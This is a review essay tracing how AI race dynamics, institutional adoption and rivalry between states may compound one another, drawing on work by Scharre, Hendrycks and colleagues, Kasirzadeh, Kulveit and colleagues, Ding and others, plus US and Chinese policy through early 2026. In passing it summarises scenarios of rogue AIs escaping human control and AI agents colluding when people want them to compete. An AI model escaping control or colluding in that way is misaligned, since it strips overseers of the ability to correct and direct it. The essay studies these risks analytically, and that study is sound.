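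Incentives also shape AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressures.

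The two kinds of influence could form a feedback loop, in which AI makes states more fearful and fearful states adopt AI more hastily. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate each half with a different case and don't follow any single case through both. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, later described a complete loop inside institutions. Organizations use AI for decisions so complex that they have trouble spotting its mistakes. They come to trust it, watch it less closely and use it more, which hides further mistakes. Pilditch argues that the harm therefore multiplies rather than adds up. This loop is plausible, but it involves only the spread of AI into institutions and can occur without a rival.

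The word "structural" can obscure who is to blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. A company could use the word as an excuse. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe's proposed test is about what would prevent another disaster, and it leaves room to blame the people who caused the earlier one. Uber's engineers chose to switch off the brake, its managers created pressure to do so, and legislators and regulators could have done more to discourage that choice.

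No one has a regulator's authority over states, so governments have to agree on what the problem is and what limits to set, and they need ways to check compliance and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe find some hope in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, because both brought rivals together to contain the effects of a technology.

### From rivalry to a crisis with less time

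In the military version of the argument, one state adopts AI because it expects another to do so. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster, even if they decided badly. In a remark that Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, he also said the country would do this only if its adversaries did and that put it at a disadvantage. That rule keeps both sides cautious as long as each can tell what the other is doing, which is difficult with software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later took a less conditional view. According to Lawfare, he ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of systems, said that "speed wins" and accepted the risk of imperfectly aligned AI in order to move fast.

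A military in a hurry may also test too little. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reports that schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows that haste can kill, but it doesn't show that foreign rivals cause the haste, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

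Once a force relies on fast systems, the people supervising them have less time to think. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) describes how a Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members. The computer had identified the jet as hostile, and the operator did not override it in time. The US Army then took the batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched its battery back to automatic, and a US Navy pilot died. Requiring a human to approve each shot is a weak safeguard if the machine supplies all the information and leaves only seconds to question it.

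Fast trading programs have caused "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) warned of a similar "flash war", which would be harder to stop because battlefields have no circuit breakers. If two automated forces began to exchange fire by mistake, the fighting might spread before either government knew how it started. AI might give leaders a war plan that is hard to change because nobody understands it. Germany's plan was also hard to change in 1914, when the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France and his generals told him that changing the mobilization plan would throw the army into chaos. AI might also help leaders rewrite such a plan quickly.

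Each step has an example, but these come from an aircraft programme, an air defence unit, financial markets and a war that began before computers. They make the sequence plausible but don't show how likely the whole of it is. The best evidence for the last step comes from the Cold War. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that failures in computerized early warning systems caused numerous near-misses. It also considers an accident at sea one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says proxy wars never grew into a war between the superpowers partly because decision times were measured in hours. If so, faster weapons would weaken that safeguard.

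### Losing control of one's own technology

Richard Danzig (2018), a former US Navy Secretary, explained in *Technology Roulette* why a military might adopt systems that it can't fully control. He wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He accepted that the United States had strong reasons to seek better technology than its opponents, since superiority can deter an attack. But deterrence only works on people who mean harm, so it can't prevent accidents. He argued that complex new systems will produce accidents, unforeseen behavior and openings for sabotage, so the American security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates.

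Competition makes this worse because rivals soon copy or steal new technology, and many of them are likely to spend less on safety. The number of ways that systems can interact also grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. That would be amplification, since each country's accidents become more dangerous when they can set off similar systems in other countries. Danzig concluded that we should expect the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and that nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

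He wanted designers to prepare for failure from the start, military planners to practise for accidents as well as attacks, and governments to work with their opponents on shared controls and ways of reporting accidents, but he did not ask the United States to stop. His report reproduces a checklist from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, for officials who want to launch a programme. Its questions include how soon a major competitor could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if somebody stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the programme, a question that addresses the security dilemma.

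### Scharre's case against the arms race

Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, argued in 2021 that many of the people who worried about military AI were wrong to call the competition an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more states of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending at abnormal rates because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a classic case.

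By that standard, military AI spending was tiny. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. Although a small share can grow quickly, the figures support Scharre. Doubling AI research in one year would have raised the whole budget by only 0.7 percent. To lift budget growth from 5 to 10 percent through AI research alone, the Pentagon would have had to add about $35 billion, making its AI research budget eight times as large.

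Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, and he expected a country's largest long-term gains to come from civilian uses that raise productivity. Most investment was private and had little to do with weapons, so counting it would make "arms race" even less accurate. That is a good objection to the term, but a test based on military budgets misses competition that companies pay for, even when armed forces can use the resulting models.

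Scharre called the competition a security dilemma and warned of two dangers that do not require large budgets. States might automate more of their forces to keep pace with each other until war became too fast for humans to control. They might also field systems before testing them properly. *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* presents military AI as a fast-growing source of instability between great powers, so its view is closer to Scharre's than the dispute over the word "race" suggests.

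He recognized forces working in the other direction. Commanders want weapons that work and troops that obey orders, and military bureaucracies adopt new technology slowly. But an organization can be slow overall and still rush one step. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight. Militaries also tolerate accidents that few other employers would accept. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the military.

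If Scharre is right, much of the compounding claim still holds. Rivalry hastens deployment, and each side's deployment makes the other feel less safe, so the two can form a feedback loop. The effects would appear in the speed and automation of armed forces rather than in their budgets. Scharre did speak of an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, where predator and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains a lasting lead.

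His account gives less support to the claim that all three pressures drive one another. He says little about developers, mentioning companies mainly to suggest that haste contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots. His argument also makes evidence from past arms races harder to apply. Studies that link arms races to war generally look for rapid growth in spending or forces, so their results may not apply to a competition without that growth.

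The choice of term affects what governments should do. Limits on numbers can end a race in ships or missiles but do little to stop a race in software. Scharre recommended better testing, openness about how each state tests its systems, and efforts to persuade other states to do the same. In 2019 the research organization RAND had found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Scharre thought that spending heavily on safety would convince a rival more than a statement would. He also advised officials to stop claiming that an arms race was under way.

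## 2023 to 2025: From lists of separate AI risks to accounts of how they feed each other

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked analysts to look beyond accidents and misuse to the incentives behind them. From 2023, several authors applied this idea to AI catastrophes in general. They listed the dangers and described how one could lead to another, and by 2025 some accounts were mostly about these connections.

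Explaining how one danger leads to another requires showing who acts, why the first danger changes what they do, and what would stop them. The race models of the previous decade include all three details for the few links they cover. The newer accounts cover far more links but often leave out one of these details.

### The race as one of four dangers

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four categories by source. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. An AI race pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions to them. Organizational risks are accidents inside the institutions that build and run AI, and rogue AIs are systems that escape human control.

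Most of the paper discusses each source of risk separately, but a short passage near the end connects them. In its first example, a company in a race spends less on information security, one of its models leaks, and someone who wants to cause harm gets hold of it. Competition has weakened safety inside an organization, which has made malicious use easier.

A leak matters because a single malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for finding new medicines so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours, it had produced designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The change to the software was small, though an attacker would still have had to make the chemicals.

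The example also shows how a race could amplify harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 5 percent chance of leaking a model in a given year, and a leaked model has a 10 percent chance of enabling an attack. The risk of an attack is then 0.5 percent, and doubling either chance raises it to 1 percent. If the race makes the company careless and its models more capable, both chances might double, which would raise the risk to 2 percent, an increase three times as large as either change would cause alone.

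However, a race also gives a company a reason to spend more on security, since a stolen model could help its rivals. Racing is therefore most likely to weaken security when managers underestimate the chance of theft, or when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

Another example contains a feedback loop. Researchers under pressure, in a company that neglects safety, mistake general improvements in their models for progress on safety. The models improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and puts more pressure on everyone. Eventually a company releases a system that nobody can control. The early steps are clear, but the paper gives little detail about how faster progress strengthens competition. Presumably rivals would hurry when they saw a better model.

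In a military example, competition makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so any later loss of control is deadlier. The race increases the damage even if it doesn't change the chance that control fails. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that technical research on controlling AI isn't enough. They also want measures that reduce several dangers at once, including safety regulation and international coordination.

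### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some harms may be survivable one at a time but not together. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive route, a single event causes the catastrophe. The standard example is a superintelligent AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything into them, including people. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a shock causes them to collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, which results from many individually minor emissions.

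She traces the accumulation through economic, political and military subsystems. In the economy, AI takes over routine mental work, and the gains go mostly to those with the resources to adapt. Governments decide which AI research to fund and which uses to allow. AI, in turn, gives governments better tools for surveillance and propagandists better tools for persuasion. Armed forces build AI into their operations, which affects relations between states and the kinds of technology developers pursue.

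The clearest loop is political. A government watches its citizens more closely, the citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Democratic institutions weaken with each round. This loop has identifiable actors with understandable motives, and a court or an election could interrupt it.

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, set in 2040, combines the three subsystems. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what to believe. Criminals have linked insecure household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a China-centred one, each with its own technology and financial system. The blocs fight with automated sanctions and digital blockades,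 and smaller countries must choose a side.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, which leads to riots. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too absorbed in their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

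The first half of this chain is a good example of amplification, because the same blackout would do less damage in a society with stable markets and trusted institutions. Researchers could test that claim by comparing similar blackouts in places with high and low trust. The second half is much less specific. Kasirzadeh attributes the wars to desperation or opportunism, which could explain almost any war, and doesn't say which states would fight or what they would hope to gain.

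Of the three pressures, the spread of AI into institutions contributes most to the scenario, because companies have introduced AI too quickly for workers to adjust. Geopolitical rivalry divides the economy and prevents a joint response. Competition among developers plays little part, because a few conglomerates already hold most of the AI capability.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread than that its damage can be permanent, because most economies recovered and connections between countries helped spread vaccines as well as the virus.

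A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also admits that researchers don't yet know how feedback loops interact, and that they would have to check any model of this against history and experiments. Without such a model, no one can say how close a society is to collapse.

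### Institutions that no longer need people

The accumulative route still ends with a shock, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without one, even if no AI system ever seeks power. The paper starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Citizens can influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they also influence them simply by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen the world without it.

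Wages account for about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending for about 70 percent. A shop sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work instead, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Unions would also lose leverage, because a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

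Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would make this change. A company that insists on close human oversight could lose business to one that doesn't. Firms can copy an AI worker as often as they like, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Finally, the expectation of automation can start to hasten it before the technology is ready. If students and employers believe that AI will soon do a job, they stop investing in the skills for it. The supply of skilled people then falls, and employers need AI more.

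People might keep a good standard of living, from shares or government payments, while they gradually lose their say over what the economy is for. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is very rich.

The state could change in a similar way. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content. If it drew most of its revenue from AI profits, it would have less reason to represent them. Political scientists have studied this problem in countries that depend on oil revenue, though they disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Their research could help check at least this step of the argument.

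Culture is the hardest of the three to picture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on an internet forum, finds the paper's main point about culture strong. The response explains that cultures have had to keep people alive and economically productive, so a belief that made its followers unable to work would have tended to die out with them. Once AI does the work, that limit disappears, and harmful ideas could spread more widely. AI could also produce much of the culture itself.

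The three changes reinforce each other because people normally use one system to protect themselves from another. Workers who are losing income can ask the state for help, but the companies that gain from replacing them can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports one expert's related view that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation.

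A hypothetical example shows how this could reinforce itself. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income and owners of capital receive 40 percent, and each group spends 1 percent of its income on politics. Workers then outspend owners by three to two. If wages fall to 20 percent of national income, owners outspend workers by four to one, and workers have less money to spend on politics when they most need it. The effect would be weaker if money buys only limited influence or if many workers also own shares.

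This is the most detailed of the new accounts. It explains why each actor would behave as predicted and suggests the order in which signs should appear. Labour's share of income should fall first, then the share of taxes that comes from work, and only then governments' attention to workers. However, the argument depends on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly all work, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60 percent through more than a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones, whereas AI may be able to do the harder tasks too.

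In this account, the most important competition is among companies that use AI, not among those that build frontier models. Adoption leads to further adoption, partly through politics. An agreement among developers to stop competing would slow this spread only if it also slowed the improvement of the models that everyone else adopts.

### Amplifier or pathway

Two papers from September 2025 give the AI race very different roles in their accounts of risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and systemic risks, and treats the race as making all three worse. Dangerous capabilities reach malicious users before defences are ready, developers have less time for safety research, and institutions come to depend on AI before society has adapted.

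These are three separate mechanisms, and the evidence for them differs. The first two follow fairly directly from a shortage of time. For the third, the paper cites financial markets, where firms competing for speed adopted automated trading before there were adequate safeguards, and flash crashes followed. Competition did hasten deployment there, but the competitors were trading firms that used the software, so it is weak evidence about a race among companies that build AI.

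Unlike most of these accounts, *The AI Risk Spectrum* also explains when competition should not increase risk. Drug companies compete hard and gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they rarely compete by cutting safety testing. Regulators can refuse to approve their products, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a proven record. AI developers face much weaker versions of these pressures. Competition therefore increases risk where companies face few consequences for carelessness, and governments can strengthen those consequences.

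However, the same paper lists the painkiller OxyContin among products that companies kept selling after they knew of the harm. Approval rules can stop drug companies from racing to skip testing, but a company can still ignore what the tests found.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han can't show how much a race increases harm to the public, because an unsafe move in their game endangered only the player who made it. In reality, much of the damage may fall on others, which would give developers less reason to be careful than the players had.

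*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists geopolitical conflict among six risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. It classifies conflict as second-order, meaning that the harm comes from the race to develop AI rather than from anything an AI system does. For example, two states could go to war over AI even if all their models worked perfectly.

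The paper says little about how each step in its pathway, from race to tension to war, leads to the next. Because any event can set off the conflict, researchers have no particular sequence to look for. The paper's historical parallel is the Cold War, when superpower rivalry made local wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense. That supports the idea that rivalry worsens existing wars, but it doesn't show that a technological race can start one.

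The two structures also suggest different remedies. If the race amplifies other risks, governments should change developers' incentives through regulation and liability. The pathway paper recommends managing relations between states and describes measures aimed at AI development as less relevant to this risk. But its diagram begins with an AI race, so slowing the race should also reduce tension between states.

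Both papers use flash crashes as evidence. The pathway paper cites the crash of May 2010 as a precedent for losing control gradually. One very large sell order set off further selling by automated traders, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding within half an hour. Although the crash took minutes, firms had spent years handing their trading over to algorithms. The two readings are compatible, since competition explains why firms adopted the software and the interaction between programs explains why prices fell so fast. The quick rebound also shows that a system can recover from a dangerous loop.

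### Feedback loops as a category of their own

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sorts structural risks by where they begin and gives harmful feedback loops their own category. Some risks start with social conditions, as when pressure from a competitor leads a company to release a model it has not tested properly. Others start with an AI system, as when recommendation algorithms change how people see politics. In harmful feedback loops, social conditions and AI systems keep driving each other. Kilian concedes that this is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, since almost any interaction can lead to another.

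One of Kilian's examples connects openness, deployment and national defence. Many programmers share their work freely as a matter of principle, and some AI developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government could build such a model into its defence systems without knowing that it has a serious flaw. It would then depend on the safety standards of a developer it doesn't control, and so would other countries whose networks connect to its own. Better testing by the government could prevent this.

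Kilian's account of conflict is looser. Kilian argues that distrust can make states adopt weapons they once thought unthinkable, and gives the example of Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, which helped bring the United States into the fighting. This example shows that restraint can collapse during a war, but it doesn't show that a new technology causes one. Kilian also describes direct links between technological progress and conflict as tenuous.

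Feedback loops can also arise between AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three kinds of failure and seven factors that can cause them. AI systems may fail to coordinate even though they share a goal, fight because their goals conflict, or collude when people want them to compete. The factors include competitive selection, which can favour undesirable behaviour, and systems that keep adapting to one another.

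Hammond and colleagues point out that making every AI faithful to its owner would not prevent conflict if the owners disagree. Two armies could each have perfectly obedient AI and still escalate. They also warn that errors which do little harm in one system can grow as other systems build on them. These claims are easier to study than claims about whole societies because researchers can put AI agents together and observe how they interact. Hammond and colleagues recommend such tests, since developers have mostly tested their systems one at a time.

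Connections between risks can also make regulation less effective. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that laws which sort AI systems into risk levels treat companies as passive. A company might split a high-risk system into parts that each fall below the legal threshold, or move the risky work to a country with weaker rules. The regulator then records better compliance while the harm continues elsewhere. This would be a good reason to track a rule's effects beyond the systems it covers, but not to expect every rule to fail. Drug regulation has the same weakness in principle and still prevents a great deal of harm.

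The table below sets the best-specified link in each of the main accounts beside one that remains an arrow.

| Account | Link with a mechanism | Link that is mostly an arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A developer saves on security, and a malicious user obtains its model | Faster progress makes competition stronger |
| Kasirzadeh | Surveillance provokes resistance, which provokes more surveillance | Blackouts and unrest lead to larger wars |
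| Kulveit and colleagues | A state that needs fewer workers has less reason to represent them | The loss of influence becomes global and permanent |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Developers cut testing where law and liability don't punish it | The race worsens every systemic risk |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | None for geopolitical conflict | A race raises tension, and any event starts a war |
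| Kilian | A state adopts an open-weight model and its hidden flaw | Distrust and new capabilities lead to conflict |

The mechanisms mostly concern companies and governments responding to money, law or public pressure, which familiar incentives can help explain. Three of the six arrows lead to conflict between states. The spread of a race from one developer to another is therefore much better explained than the step from a race to a war, although that step has the most serious consequences.

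Several authors, including Pilditch, call these interactions non-linear, which means that effects are out of proportion to causes. The term doesn't imply that the harm will grow uncontrollably. Pilditch adds that researchers usually need simulations to study the interactions quantitatively.

### Uneven adoption and organized resistance

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of AI catastrophe, mainly those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. It bases this critique on the observation that societies rarely accept a disruptive technology all at once or without a fight. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, credits these authors with bringing society into the study of AI catastrophe, but thinks they still treat people as bystanders while technology drives events.

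Jedlička first objects that they assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a long tradition of protecting workers, which may help it absorb job losses. China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI and what the public hears about it. The United States has relied largely on voluntary standards. Jedlička expects these differences to make AI spread at different speeds and with different results, so a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

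He also objects that the feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse. People have organized against technologies that threatened them. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during a strike in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the Luddites were.

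The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes two rival blocs, riots and citizens who resist surveillance. But it is right about their effect, since the resistance only brings more surveillance and the riots only deepen the crisis. In the scenario, protests never lead to better laws, and governments don't learn from early failures. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, but they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to prevent this.

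Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and he offers the historical comparisons as aids to thought, not predictions. Resistance can also add to the danger. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before anyone has built it. People might fight over a future that never arrives, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

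Uneven adoption may not undermine Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they expect those who resist the pressure to adopt AI to lose out eventually to those who don't. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One protects human jobs and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other automates freely and grows by 6 percent. After 20 years, the cautious country is about 50 percent richer and its citizens may be quite content, but the other's economy is more than twice as large as its own, so its relative power has halved.

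Whether the country keeps its protections may then depend on its relations with the neighbor. A country with reliable allies can accept relative decline, but one that fears attack has a strong reason to automate too. Institutional differences are therefore most likely to survive where rivalry is mild. Intense rivalry could produce the uniform adoption that Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios wrongly assume.

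## 2024 to 2026: Adoption of AI becomes part of the contest between states

The cautious country in that example loses ground because its neighbor uses AI more widely, regardless of which country invented it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, built a theory of national power on this idea in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. If he is right, a government that worries about a rival also has to worry about how quickly its own hospitals, factories and ministries adopt AI.

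### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding argues that a general-purpose technology adds most to a country's power when it spreads through the whole economy, which takes decades. The country where it spreads furthest gains the most, even if another country invented it. An older theory holds that great powers rise by dominating a few new industries. In its review of Ding's book, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the older theory to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon.

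Ding tests the two theories on past industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding argues that it did so because American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did dominate parts of both industries, but American businesses made wider use of computers, and the United States kept its lead.

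An early start with AI may matter little if adoption is slow. Suppose AI raises the output of any firm that adopts it by 30 percent. Country A gets the technology two years before country B, but only 3 percent of A's firms adopt it each year, compared with 6 percent of B's. B catches up four years after A starts. After ten years, 48 percent of B's firms use AI and 30 percent of A's do, so output has risen by about 14 percent in B and 9 percent in A.

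Ding makes a fairly narrow claim. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that in the book he tried to explain how technology would have produced Britain's rise if it was the main cause, rather than give every reason for that rise. He also has only a few industrial revolutions to study, and none of them involved a technology that could speed up its own development. If AI does that, an early lead could be worth much more than it was in the past.

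The theory weakens the case for rushing to build the best model, since a lead of a few months matters little over several decades. Ding told The Wire China that political leaders fixate on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. But the theory also makes ordinary adoption strategically important. A privacy rule that delays AI in hospitals now seems to reduce the country's power, which gives a minister who wants to repeal the rule a national security argument. Training more engineers, as Ding's history suggests, would be a slower and safer response.

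### Adoption as government policy

Governments soon acted on similar reasoning, whether or not they took it from Ding. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that the main obstacle to AI's benefits is "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organizations, and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry.

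Much of the plan concerns deregulation. It asks federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder the development or deployment of AI, and to take a state's AI rules into account when they award AI-related funding. It also calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under the previous administration. But the plan's explanations for slow adoption in fields such as healthcare include distrust of the technology, a lack of clear standards for managing its risks, and complicated regulation. Repealing rules addresses only the complicated regulation, and could make the distrust worse.

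Under one recommendation, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would regularly compare how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI for national security, then adjust their own programmes. This would make rivalry a routine part of official decisions about deploying AI. If China did the same, every advance on one side would give the other a reason to respond. The comparisons could also calm both sides by showing that a rival had done less than they feared, as satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites did in 1961, but only if analysts can measure adoption accurately.

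The plan acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore asks for research into understanding and controlling AI. Such research could prevent accidents, but the plan's stated reason for it is to let the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI more fully. This resembles the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model, where safer technology encourages states to deploy more of it.

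The White House also wants other countries to adopt American AI. The official web summary of *America's AI Action Plan* calls on the government to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the plan's key measures were only proposals, though President Trump signed three executive orders alongside it to implement some of them. By October 2025 the Commerce Department was inviting companies to join an AI exports programme, according to AI Law Wiki's entry *America's AI Action Plan*.

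China set numerical targets in August 2025, a month after the White House published its plan. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It covers six fields, including scientific research, industry, consumption and government. The targets are hard to interpret because the devices include phones, cars and household appliances, so China could reach 70 percent because people bought new phones, even if its factories changed little.

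AI Plus is weaker evidence of a race than the American plan is. The State Council presents AI as a means of economic development and as an "international public good", and an opinion article in the South China Morning Post notes that the policy stops short of pursuing AGI. Nor can AI Plus simply be a reply to Washington, since the Chinese government had already announced an initiative of that name in March 2024. But the State Council also wants AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security". An American official who reads the targets may see a challenge in them whatever China intended, which is how a security dilemma starts.

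### Chips: withholding them and selling them

A country needs computer chips to run AI as well as to train it, so limits on chips slow a rival's adoption of AI and its research. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China without a licence. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, then made weaker chips that fell just within the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later.

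US export policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. The Trump administration also blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits, in April, but it reversed the block in July and arranged in August to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with 25 percent going to the government. Meanwhile, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

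Each of these positions can be defended as a way to compete with China. Withholding chips limits what Chinese developers can build and how many people can use it. Selling them helps fund the next generation of American chips and gives Chinese companies less reason to switch to domestic suppliers. The reversals suggest that commercial interests can weaken a policy that rivalry produced. Weakening the policy doesn't necessarily ease the rivalry, because the sales also give China more computing power to compete with.

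The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. The controls probably explain part of this gap, but American companies also spend far more on data centres, and the figures don't show how much each contributes.

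### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy in a six-page memorandum on January 9. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that "speed wins" and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also used the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had advised officials to avoid.

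The memorandum requires suppliers to be able to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth made this a main criterion for buying AI. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes testing and certification. Officials must report each month on how fast the leading projects deploy AI, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of it face a funding review. The memorandum also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", the condition at the centre of the department's later dispute with Anthropic.

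Under the 30-day rule, if competition leads developers to release models more often, the armed forces have to adopt new models more often too. Suppose a full military evaluation takes four months and a developer releases a new model every three. If the armed forces waited for each evaluation to finish, they would always be using a model that its developer had already replaced. Hegseth ruled out waiting, so they would have to shorten the evaluation, run most of it before release or finish it after soldiers had started using the model. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes a senior official's promise that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry".

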